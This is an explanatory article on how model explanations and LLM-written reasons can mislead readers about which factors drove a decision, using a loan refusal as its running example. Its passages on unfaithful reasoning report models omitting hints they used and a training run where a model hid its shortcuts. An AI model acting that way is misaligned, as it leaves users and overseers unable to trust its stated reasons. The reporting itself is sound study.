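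Auditors with less access have to look for signs of cherry-picking in the explanations themselves, and chance can hide those signs. The tested method searches partly at random, so its answers vary from run to run. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any factor and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run gave shorter explanations on average, although it had fewer options. An auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to be longer would have been wrong about those pairs. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more hope in standard, reproducible procedures than in detecting a biased choice afterwards.

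## Do the reasons language models write invite the same mistake?

An auditor can check a lender's counterfactuals only if the lender follows a stated rule for choosing them. Language models such as Claude and GPT also write reasons for their answers, but they follow no stated rule for choosing those reasons.

Suppose a lender pastes the refused applicant's file into a chatbot and asks for a decision and a reason. SHAP's figure for debt at least comes from running the model, whereas a chatbot generates "the applicant's debt is too high" piece by piece, like any other text. It may have learned to name the factors that affect its answers, but nothing guarantees that it does, and high debt is a reason most people would expect in a refusal.

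Such reasons still carry information, since seeing them made other models better at predicting an answer in the forward simulation test by Mayne and colleagues. But a written reason is more ambiguous than a score. "The applicant's debt is too high" could be a description of how the chatbot reached its decision, or an argument that the applicant is a bad risk. The argument could be good even if the applicant's debt had no effect on the decision.

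### Testing the factors a model names

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested whether language models name the factors their decisions depend on. They gave models two tasks, with 100 invented cases for each. In the first, models matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors, using 18 facts about the client, such as age and assets. In the second, they rated the risk of a user's request to a chatbot from 1 to 5. Each request combined an ordinary question with three or four risky passages, such as personal data or an attempt to get round the chatbot's rules (a jailbreak).

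For every case, the model also had to pick from a fixed list the three factors that had influenced it most, in order. The researchers then changed the input and ran the model again, three times for each change:

- Necessity = how often the output changed when only this factor changed
- Sufficiency = how often the output stayed the same when only this factor remained

To test necessity in the advisor task, they replaced a fact with the most different value available, such as the highest income band instead of the lowest. To test sufficiency, they replaced the other 17 facts about the client with "unknown". In the risk task, they deleted passages.

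Using such extreme replacements can change the test's result. In the loan model, an average credit history wouldn't have reversed the refusal, but an unusually long one that adds 0.9 would have brought the total to +0.1, so the short credit history was necessary by this test.

These are the averages across models:

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a request |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the model's order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
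| Rank correlation between the model's order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. With three factors and no ties, swapping two neighbouring factors gives 0.5, so the models' orders were only loosely related to the measured ones.

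The percentages in the lower rows depend heavily on how many factors a model could leave out. A request had at most four risky passages, so a model that named three could miss only one. In the advisor task, the researchers compared the strongest of about 15 unnamed factors with the weakest of three named ones. If all 18 facts had an even chance of changing the recommendation in each trial, an unnamed one would beat the weakest named one about 98% of the time, whichever three the model named. The 58% is therefore a reason not to take the three named factors for the three strongest, but it doesn't mean that the models chose badly 58% of the time.

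The first factor named was a better guide. In the advisor task, changing it altered the recommendation 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the second, 48% for the third and 70% for the strongest unnamed factor. But keeping only the first factor preserved the recommendation less than half the time. Keeping only the strongest unnamed factor preserved it 49% of the time, a higher average than for any of the three named factors. Someone who reads "because of your age" can reasonably guess that a very different age would have changed the advice, but not that everyone of that age would get the same advice.

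Some of the measured necessity is probably just sensitivity to wording. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, two Claude models changed their ratings about 31% of the time, counting even one-point changes.

The models also named some factors more often than their influence justified. They cited jailbreak attempts more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice scored higher on both tests. The researchers suggest that models may emphasise the category that sounds most serious. A supervisor who counted the reasons given would misjudge what drove the ratings.

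GPT-5.4 chose factors better when it reasoned for longer, but its ranking of the three factors did not improve steadily. With reasoning turned off, 76% of its advisor explanations left out a factor more sufficient than the weakest one it named. At the highest reasoning setting, 40% did. The researchers counted GPT-5.4 once for each of four settings, so it makes up half of the study's "eight models".

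Even the factor a model named first could change when researchers repeated the question. With the fixed list, about 24% of the top three positions held a different factor. When models could use their own words, around 90% did, though much of that was rephrasing.

The task required models to list exactly three factors, so a model that relied on five had to omit two. Even if the model ranked every factor correctly, a reader who took the three for a complete list would make the same mistake as the applicant whose letter lists only high debt.

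### Influences that go unmentioned

Other researchers have planted an influence in the input and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the problem persists. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

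So a reader can infer very little when a model leaves a factor out. In the earlier example, an applicant who thought there was a 50% chance that credit history had counted heavily could lower it to 9% when the loan officer didn't mention it, because the officer would nearly always have mentioned a factor that did. Suppose a chatbot mentions a factor it used only 25% of the time, and never mentions one it didn't use. If it doesn't mention credit history, the chance falls only to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.5), or 43%. The 25% is only an illustration, because models may be readier to mention an ordinary factor such as credit history than a hint that looks like cheating. The right figure would also depend on how the company trained the model, which an applicant can't know.

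### Trust in wrong answers

People might still be able to tell when a written reason supports a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested this with 205 people from a US university and a paid-task website. Each person saw an AI system's answers to 40 multiple-choice questions, 10 answered correctly and 30 incorrectly. A language model had written a short explanation supporting each answer, and the researchers had removed the least convincing explanations. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the reason for their rating.

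The researchers' main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust when the answer is wrong − average trust when the answer is right

Someone who could always spot a wrong answer would have a large negative gap. A gap of zero means people trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

The paper emphasises that average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). But those averages cover only the 65% of ratings that people said they had based on the explanation. When people relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Someone who recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge would usually give that as the reason for their rating, so the rating wouldn't be counted in the first group. Across all ratings, average trust works out at about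 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.80 for right ones. People could therefore tell the difference to some extent, but a gap of 0.37 is small on a seven-point scale.

The gap varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
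| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 versus 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

One of the seven reasoning styles used in the explanations cited factors. For example, it might base an investment recommendation on the client's age, income stability and long-term aims. People trusted this style more than a plain statement of the answer in four of the subject groups: business, politics and history, social sciences and law, and mathematics and logic. In the sciences, it made little difference. Analogies and examples raised trust in the same four groups, so the advantage wasn't specific to citing factors. Because the result concerns only trust, it doesn't show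 whether citing factors made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues conclude that explanations are most persuasive when they look like expert communication. The broad comparisons support this, since explanations with citations and statistics earned more trust in nearly every subject. The ranking of combinations is much weaker evidence. Seven styles of reasoning, three types of evidence, three tones and two formats make 126 combinations, and the best one had a gap of +0.91. If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination would have about 45 for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. By a rough calculation, the best of 126 equally persuasive combinations would have a gap of about that size by chance.

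Younger people and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and about −0.5 or more negative for every older group. It was −0.19 for people with some college education or an associate degree, −0.26 for those who had only finished high school, and −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. These may not be separate effects, since 84 of the 205 participants were under 25 and many of them may still have been students.

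The paper's data don't clearly support its claim that people who strongly trusted AI beforehand were also among the most vulnerable. Their trust dropped the most for wrong answers, from 5.78 to 4.61, and ended up lower than that of people who only "somewhat" trusted AI (4.80). The group also had only about five people.

No group in the study saw wrong answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added. Participants rated how much they trusted the explanation, which isn't the same as accepting the answer. They had nothing at stake, and three-quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, which is far worse than people would expect from a chatbot they chose to use.

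### Wrong labels, with and without reasons

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing comparison. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, which is much older and weaker than today's models.

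Adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression gives these average ratings:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Right label and explanation | Wrong label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 2.61 | 3.77 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the label. Compared with a correct label, a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points without an explanation and by 1.03 with one, a difference of 0.32 (p = 0.009). For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.01 points without an explanation and by 1.41 with one. People who saw wrong labels with explanations believed false headlines slightly more than true ones.

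But when 610 other people judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black, a wrong label was enough to change their minds, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading.

People who rated their own knowledge of a headline's topic higher believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. In Fan and colleagues' study, however, people who relied on their own knowledge were better at spotting wrong answers. The two results are compatible because people can feel knowledgeable about a topic without knowing the answer to a particular question.

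Some of the deceptive explanations would not have proved the label even if they had been true. For a false headline about the US health official Anthony Fauci winning the Nobel Peace Prize, one explanation was that he had been honoured for research on HIV, which wouldn't show that he had won this prize. Explanations with such gaps raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than logically valid ones (p = 0.02), so readers do sometimes notice that a reason isn't sufficient. For true headlines with a wrong label, such gaps made no significant difference.

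### Is single-factor reasoning to blame?

These experiments show that written reasons can mislead people, but not that single-factor reasoning is the cause. In their bail experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people explanations of a model and changed which of its factors they saw. Fan and colleagues changed the style, evidence, tone and format of arguments for an answer, and Danry and colleagues changed whether people saw an argument at all. Neither team asked participants what else the AI system might have relied on. Someone who accepts a false claim about Fauci may not have ignored any factor.

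There are other explanations for why written reasons persuade people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people believed long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who checked facts with AI support. Those who trusted the system more followed its advice more often and used the underlying evidence less. One participant who didn't trust it "had to check what it claimed". The links between trust and behaviour are correlations, so they don't show whether trust led people to use the evidence less.

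People may also judge an explanation by how it looks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined a question-answering task in which people chose among AI systems' explanations. Whether an explanation contained quotations predicted people's choices with 70% accuracy, and overlap in wording did so with 63%. The coherence of the reasoning, as rated by a language model, better predicted whether the answer was right, with 72% accuracy. Relying on quotations alone would resemble single-factor reasoning, but it concerns the explanation's text rather than the factors behind the answer. The researchers tested each feature separately, so people may have combined several.

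The closest thing to a test of whether the number of reasons matters is an additional analysis in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the headline study. The researchers used GPT-4 to split each deceptive explanation into separate facts and included the number of facts in a regression. But they didn't vary that number while keeping the rest of the explanation the same. There were only 28 deceptive headline explanations, each for a different headline, so any effect of the number of facts would be hard to separate from differences in length, subject and plausibility.

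The preprint does report that longer deceptive explanations were less convincing when they argued that a true headline was false. Each extra word was associated with 0.03 points more belief in the headline. For false headlines, length had no detectable effect. A longer explanation doesn't necessarily give more reasons, so this result doesn't show whether one reason persuades people more than four.

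An experiment could test the effect of the number of reasons by giving everyone the same wrong answer, with explanations that match in length and tone but either develop one reason or briefly list four. Research on causes suggests opposite predictions. If people stop looking once they have one adequate cause, as Shaklee and Fischhoff proposed, the extra reasons should add little trust. If people prefer answers that join several causes, as they did when Zemla and colleagues asked about China's population, the list of four should be more convincing. The experiment should also ask participants what else they thought had affected the answer, since they could trust an explanation that gives one reason without believing it was the only one.

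## What helps people weigh several factors?

A letter listing all three factors that counted against the refused applicant would correct the belief that credit history did no harm. The applicant could still plan around debt alone, or decide that making fewer applications would solve their money problems. Researchers have tried several remedies for such mistakes, but have tested few of them on people reading an explanation of a model.

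### Explaining what an explanation leaves open

For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A six-factor model had scored an applicant called Alex 31 out of 100, and he needed 50 for a higher credit limit. Participants looked at three explanations, one at a time: signed scores from SHAP, a counterfactual, and curves that showed how Alex's score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, they said which three factors had mattered most, whether a particular factor had raised or lowered the score, what increasing that factor would do, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations could answer all four questions.

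People mostly understood what they saw. All nine realised, for example, that Alex would have to make the counterfactual's changes together. But they rarely concluded that an explanation lacked the information they wanted. Seven mistook the factors in the counterfactual for the most important ones, an error that was also common in the 2024 study of health risks. All nine ranked the factors by the size or shape of the curves, although a steep curve shows only what a change would do. Four used the signed scores to decide whether to raise or lower each factor. One of them reasoned that three factors had lowered Alex's score, "so their values were low and we need to increase them", but the same reasoning would wrongly lead the loan applicant to borrow more.

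Extra explanations did not reliably correct these errors. When the researchers put all three explanations on one screen, the answer to every question was there, but people tended to stick with the explanation they found clearest and use the others to support it. One participant ranked the factors from the curves, and when the SHAP scores seemed to match that ranking, took this as proof that curves were a good way to rank factors. The researchers then provided a chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation. Even after reading the importance scores, one person still believed that any factor in the counterfactual must be important, because nothing in the chatbot's answers had challenged that belief.

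The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to challenge single-factor reasoning. If someone asks a question that the explanation on screen can't answer, the chatbot first says why and then presents an explanation that can. In a trial with 316 people, some had this chatbot, some had a version that explained the limits without offering another explanation, and the rest had only the original explanation and a short note on what it conveyed. Each person saw either signed scores or curves. They practised on two applicants and then, without the chatbot, answered ten questions about two new ones. For six questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

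| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot also gives another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, "cannot tell" questions | 29% | 50% | 66% |
| Signed scores, answerable questions | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| Curves, "cannot tell" questions | 16% | 34% | 61% |

People recognised unsupported conclusions more often with the full chatbot than with the explanation alone, by 37 percentage points for signed scores and 44 for curves. Their accuracy on answerable questions also rose by about 13 points for both, so they hadn't just learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. For signed scores, the paper's overall accuracy figures are 49% without a chatbot and 76% with the full one, but the rows above imply 44% and 72%. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

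Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions. Only people with a chatbot were told that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and they also received sample questions about its limits. They spent around six minutes longer on the study. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same instructions and a similar amount of practice. The chatbot also makes mistakes. In a check of 100 questions, its language model chose the right tool for 83.

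The trial is good evidence that people can learn not to read a ranking into a chart that doesn't contain one. It included no counterfactuals and no questions about whether a factor missing from the explanation had affected the score, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same approach would help an applicant whose letter names only debt.

### Warnings

A printed warning costs far less than a chatbot, but the evidence on whether warnings work is mixed. In Tešić and Hahn's study, a note that correlations need not be causes removed the extra influence that counterfactuals had on people's salary advice. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the law students in their bail study a similar warning, but most of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender still trusted the model.

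The two warnings probably worked differently because the readers made different mistakes. In the salary study, people treated factors in a prediction as ways to raise their friend's pay, which is the mistake the note described. The law students assumed the model used only the factors they could see. Someone can accept that an explanation is correlational and still believe it is complete. The salary study also reminded people of the note just before the questions.

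A warning for the loan applicant would therefore need to address the conclusion they are likely to draw. "Other factors may also have affected this decision" is better than nothing, but it leaves out which factors and whether they mattered. The lender could instead write, "Your short credit history and recent applications also lowered your score. Reducing your debt to the average would not have been enough on its own." Xuan and colleagues cite teaching research in which people gave up misconceptions more readily when they learned both that a belief was wrong and what was right. Goyal and colleagues' participants likewise recognised a model's bias more often once they knew which universities were associated with women. But nobody seems to have compared different warnings in refusal letters.

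### Signs, groups and joint changes

Signed scores help people who would otherwise ignore some of the factors. In the *CoAX* study, people shown signed scores mostly added them up, and they predicted the model's output more accurately than people shown unsigned scores. But four of the nine people interviewed about Alex misread the signs as showing which way to change each factor. A lender could reduce that risk by printing the applicant's value and the average beside each score, for example "you owe £22,000; the average is £10,000" next to "−1.2".

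Grouping related factors might also keep an important factor from looking less important than it is. When the weight of debt is split between debt and monthly repayments, a short credit history becomes the top factor. A combined entry for "debt and repayments" would restore the −1.2. But grouping can also hide a factor's effect. If the lender combined debt with income under "finances", the good income would cancel half of the effect of the debt, leaving −0.6, and the applicant might conclude that debt hardly mattered. There seems to be little or no evidence on how readers respond to grouped factors.

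The most direct way to keep people from planning around one factor is to show them the effect of changing several together. An applicant who reads that an average debt would give a score of 38%, an average credit history 31%, and both together 60% doesn't have to work out from a ranking whether one change is enough. Showing joint changes can also distinguish the AND lender from the OR lender, which had identical SHAP scores. An applicant with high debt and a short history has to fix both problems at the OR lender, but only one at the AND lender.

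Curves that vary one factor at a time can't replace these tests. All nine people in the interviews combined the effects from separate curves to work out how Alex could reach 50, and Xuan and colleagues count this as a use the curves support. Adding the effects is safe if the model itself adds up its factors. But their model was a neural network, in which factors can interact, so the combined effect might be larger or smaller than the sum. For an applicant with both problems at the OR lender, both curves would be flat, so someone who added their effects would conclude that nothing could help.

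There can be too many joint changes to show them all. Three unfavourable factors make only three pairs, but 130 factors make 8,385, so someone has to choose which to show. If readers chose, the lender wouldn't have that power. The Explanation Navigator's software can recalculate a score after changes to an applicant's factors, but the trial didn't measure whether using this function improved anyone's plans.

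### Practice in combining causes

Kuhn (2007), in *Reasoning About Multiple Variables*, studied whether children who can identify several causes will also use them together. Thirty fourth-graders, typically nine or ten years old, used software about ancient sea voyages to work out which of five features, such as crew size and hull shape, affected a ship's progress. They did this by choosing pairs of voyages to compare. Three features had equal effects and two had none. At the start, on a similar task about earthquakes, no child compared two cases that differed in only one feature and drew the right conclusion. After an average of about seven sessions over nine weeks, most could do this.

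The children also predicted the results of new voyages and marked the features that had influenced each prediction. They tended not to use all the causes they had identified and were inconsistent about which ones they used. A child might count crew size for one ship and ignore it for the next. In an earlier study that Kuhn describes, almost half of the participants typically said that only one of the five features had influenced their prediction.

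The children were much like the applicant who agrees that credit history counted but bases their plans on debt. They knew about the other causes, so reminding them would probably not have helped much. They also had little chance to learn how to combine the causes. The only feedback they got was that their earlier predictions had not been entirely correct, which didn't show them whether they had missed a cause or misjudged the effect of one.

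Later programmes got better results by giving adolescents practice in combining causes. Kuhn and Modrek report that after several sessions, young adolescents became much more likely to choose the best evidence against a causal claim, which is evidence that the supposed cause had failed to produce the outcome. A group without the practice most often chose evidence for a rival cause. In Lesperance and Kuhn (2023), *Breadth and relevance of multivariable inquiry supports deep understanding of science practice*, urban adolescents investigated and argued about a database with many variables. They got better at recognising when two causal claims conflict and when both can be true. They benefited more when the material covered several topics relevant to their own lives.

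Training makes more sense for loan officers and job counsellors, who read explanations every day and make decisions about other people, than for applicants, who won't take a course before reading a refusal letter. It would need its own test, because the school programmes taught causes in the world, and professionals also have to remember that a factor can change a model's score without causing the outcome.

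### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another approach uses cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts meant to make people reason more carefully in general. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and tried to make each meal healthier by swapping the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons, but it misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One version made people answer before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

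When the system was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who immediately saw its suggestion and reasons followed it 64% of the time. With the prompts, that fell to 48%. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI system got 49% right on the same meals, so the prompts undid only part of the harm from the bad advice.

Across all the meals, the prompts made almost no difference: people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Since the system was right three-quarters of the time, these figures imply that when its advice was good, people did slightly worse with prompts (roughly 67%) than without (72%). The prompts would help more if the system were wrong more often, or if following bad advice did more harm than rejecting good advice.

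People also rated the versions with prompts as more complex than those without (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They liked and trusted the versions with prompts slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that relies on satisfaction ratings could drop the version that best protects its customers.

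Buçinca and colleagues report that prompts mainly benefited people who enjoy demanding thought. That was true for the complete answer, which required both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the system was wrong, accuracy on the complete answer rose from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The two groups gained about equally in identifying the ingredient to remove.

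The content of a prompt matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort, although users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Similarly, an applicant might gain more from being asked "What does this letter assume about the rest of your application?" than from a "what if" question, even if they would prefer the "what if" question.

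Prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. Withholding part of an explanation to make people think has also had limited success. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. People relied less on wrong suggestions when given partial explanations than when given none, but they relied on them least when given full explanations. Someone with a full explanation of a shortest path can probably check it by adding up the distances, but a loan applicant can't check a lender's decision that way.

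None of these experiments measured how many factors people considered. Prompts might still help people consider more than one, because someone who has written down a short credit history as a possible problem is more likely to notice that the letter doesn't mention it. Researchers could test this by asking half of a group of applicants to list likely reasons for a rejection before reading the letter, then asking everyone what they would change before reapplying.

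### When the provider wants to mislead

All these remedies assume the provider is willing to help. If the provider chooses factors to hide a problem, readers need a way to ask about those it left out.

In the bail study, six law students could question the model through MUSE, the software that Lakkaraju and Bastani had adapted to produce the misleading explanations. If a student asked how the model treated defendants of different races, MUSE returned separate rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model, compared with 70% and 88% of the students who saw the two explanations without race and gender. This is encouraging, but with so few students the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 64%. The six were the students left over from the main experiment, and they had already named factors a bail model shouldn't use, so they had a good idea of what to ask. A loan applicant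 who has never thought about monthly repayments won't ask about them. Questioning also fails if the provider controls the software and its answers are false.

A second explanation from an independent source would make it harder for a provider to choose a convenient one. It helps most when the explanations disagree, since the applicant then knows that the top factor depends on the method. Agreement proves less, because a model's owner can make both LIME and SHAP report a harmless factor, as Slack and colleagues showed. Some of the people interviewed about Alex also treated apparent agreement between explanations as support for a mistaken reading, so two reports that put debt first could make an applicant more confident that debt was the whole reason.

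An individual also has too little information to check an explanation properly. One check is to compare the decisions and explanations given to many similar applicants for consistency, but a customer usually has only their own. An auditor with access to the model can run it on as many cases as necessary and change a factor such as race to see whether the decision changes. This can expose a factor the explanation omitted, if the auditor looks for it and tests enough people (ten cases were too few in Hinns and colleagues' simulation).

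Even after a thorough audit, the owner could replace the model, or use one model to make decisions and another to explain them. Companies often keep their models secret, so customers couldn't tell. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this problem.

ExpProof uses two cryptographic tools to prevent this. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the model's weights. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later find different weights that fit it. For each application, the lender then sends the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant verify that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, without revealing the model.

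LIME bases its explanation on randomly altered copies of the case, so a lender could try different sets until one gave a convenient answer. In ExpProof, the lender and the applicant each supply a random number, and the sum determines the copies, so neither can choose them. The proof also has to cover the linear model that LIME fits to the copies. Repeating the fit inside the proof would be slow, so the lender instead proves that the fitted model is within a small margin of the best possible one, which takes much less computing.

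Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 factors. For standard LIME and small neural networks, a proof took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that first searches for the nearest case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. These times are practical for a loan application, but the networks had only two layers, with 16 hidden units, and much larger models would presumably take longer.

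A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Yadav and colleagues point out that an owner can train a biased model so that its explanations hide the bias, and ExpProof would then certify that a misleading explanation was computed correctly. Ruling this out would require a proof of how the owner trained the model.

A proof also does not change how people read the explanation. LIME reports a fixed number of factors, five in the experiments, and the lender can commit to that number in advance. If a lender committed to one factor, an explanation that named only debt could pass every check. An applicant who thought debt was the only reason might then trust the explanation more because of the proof.
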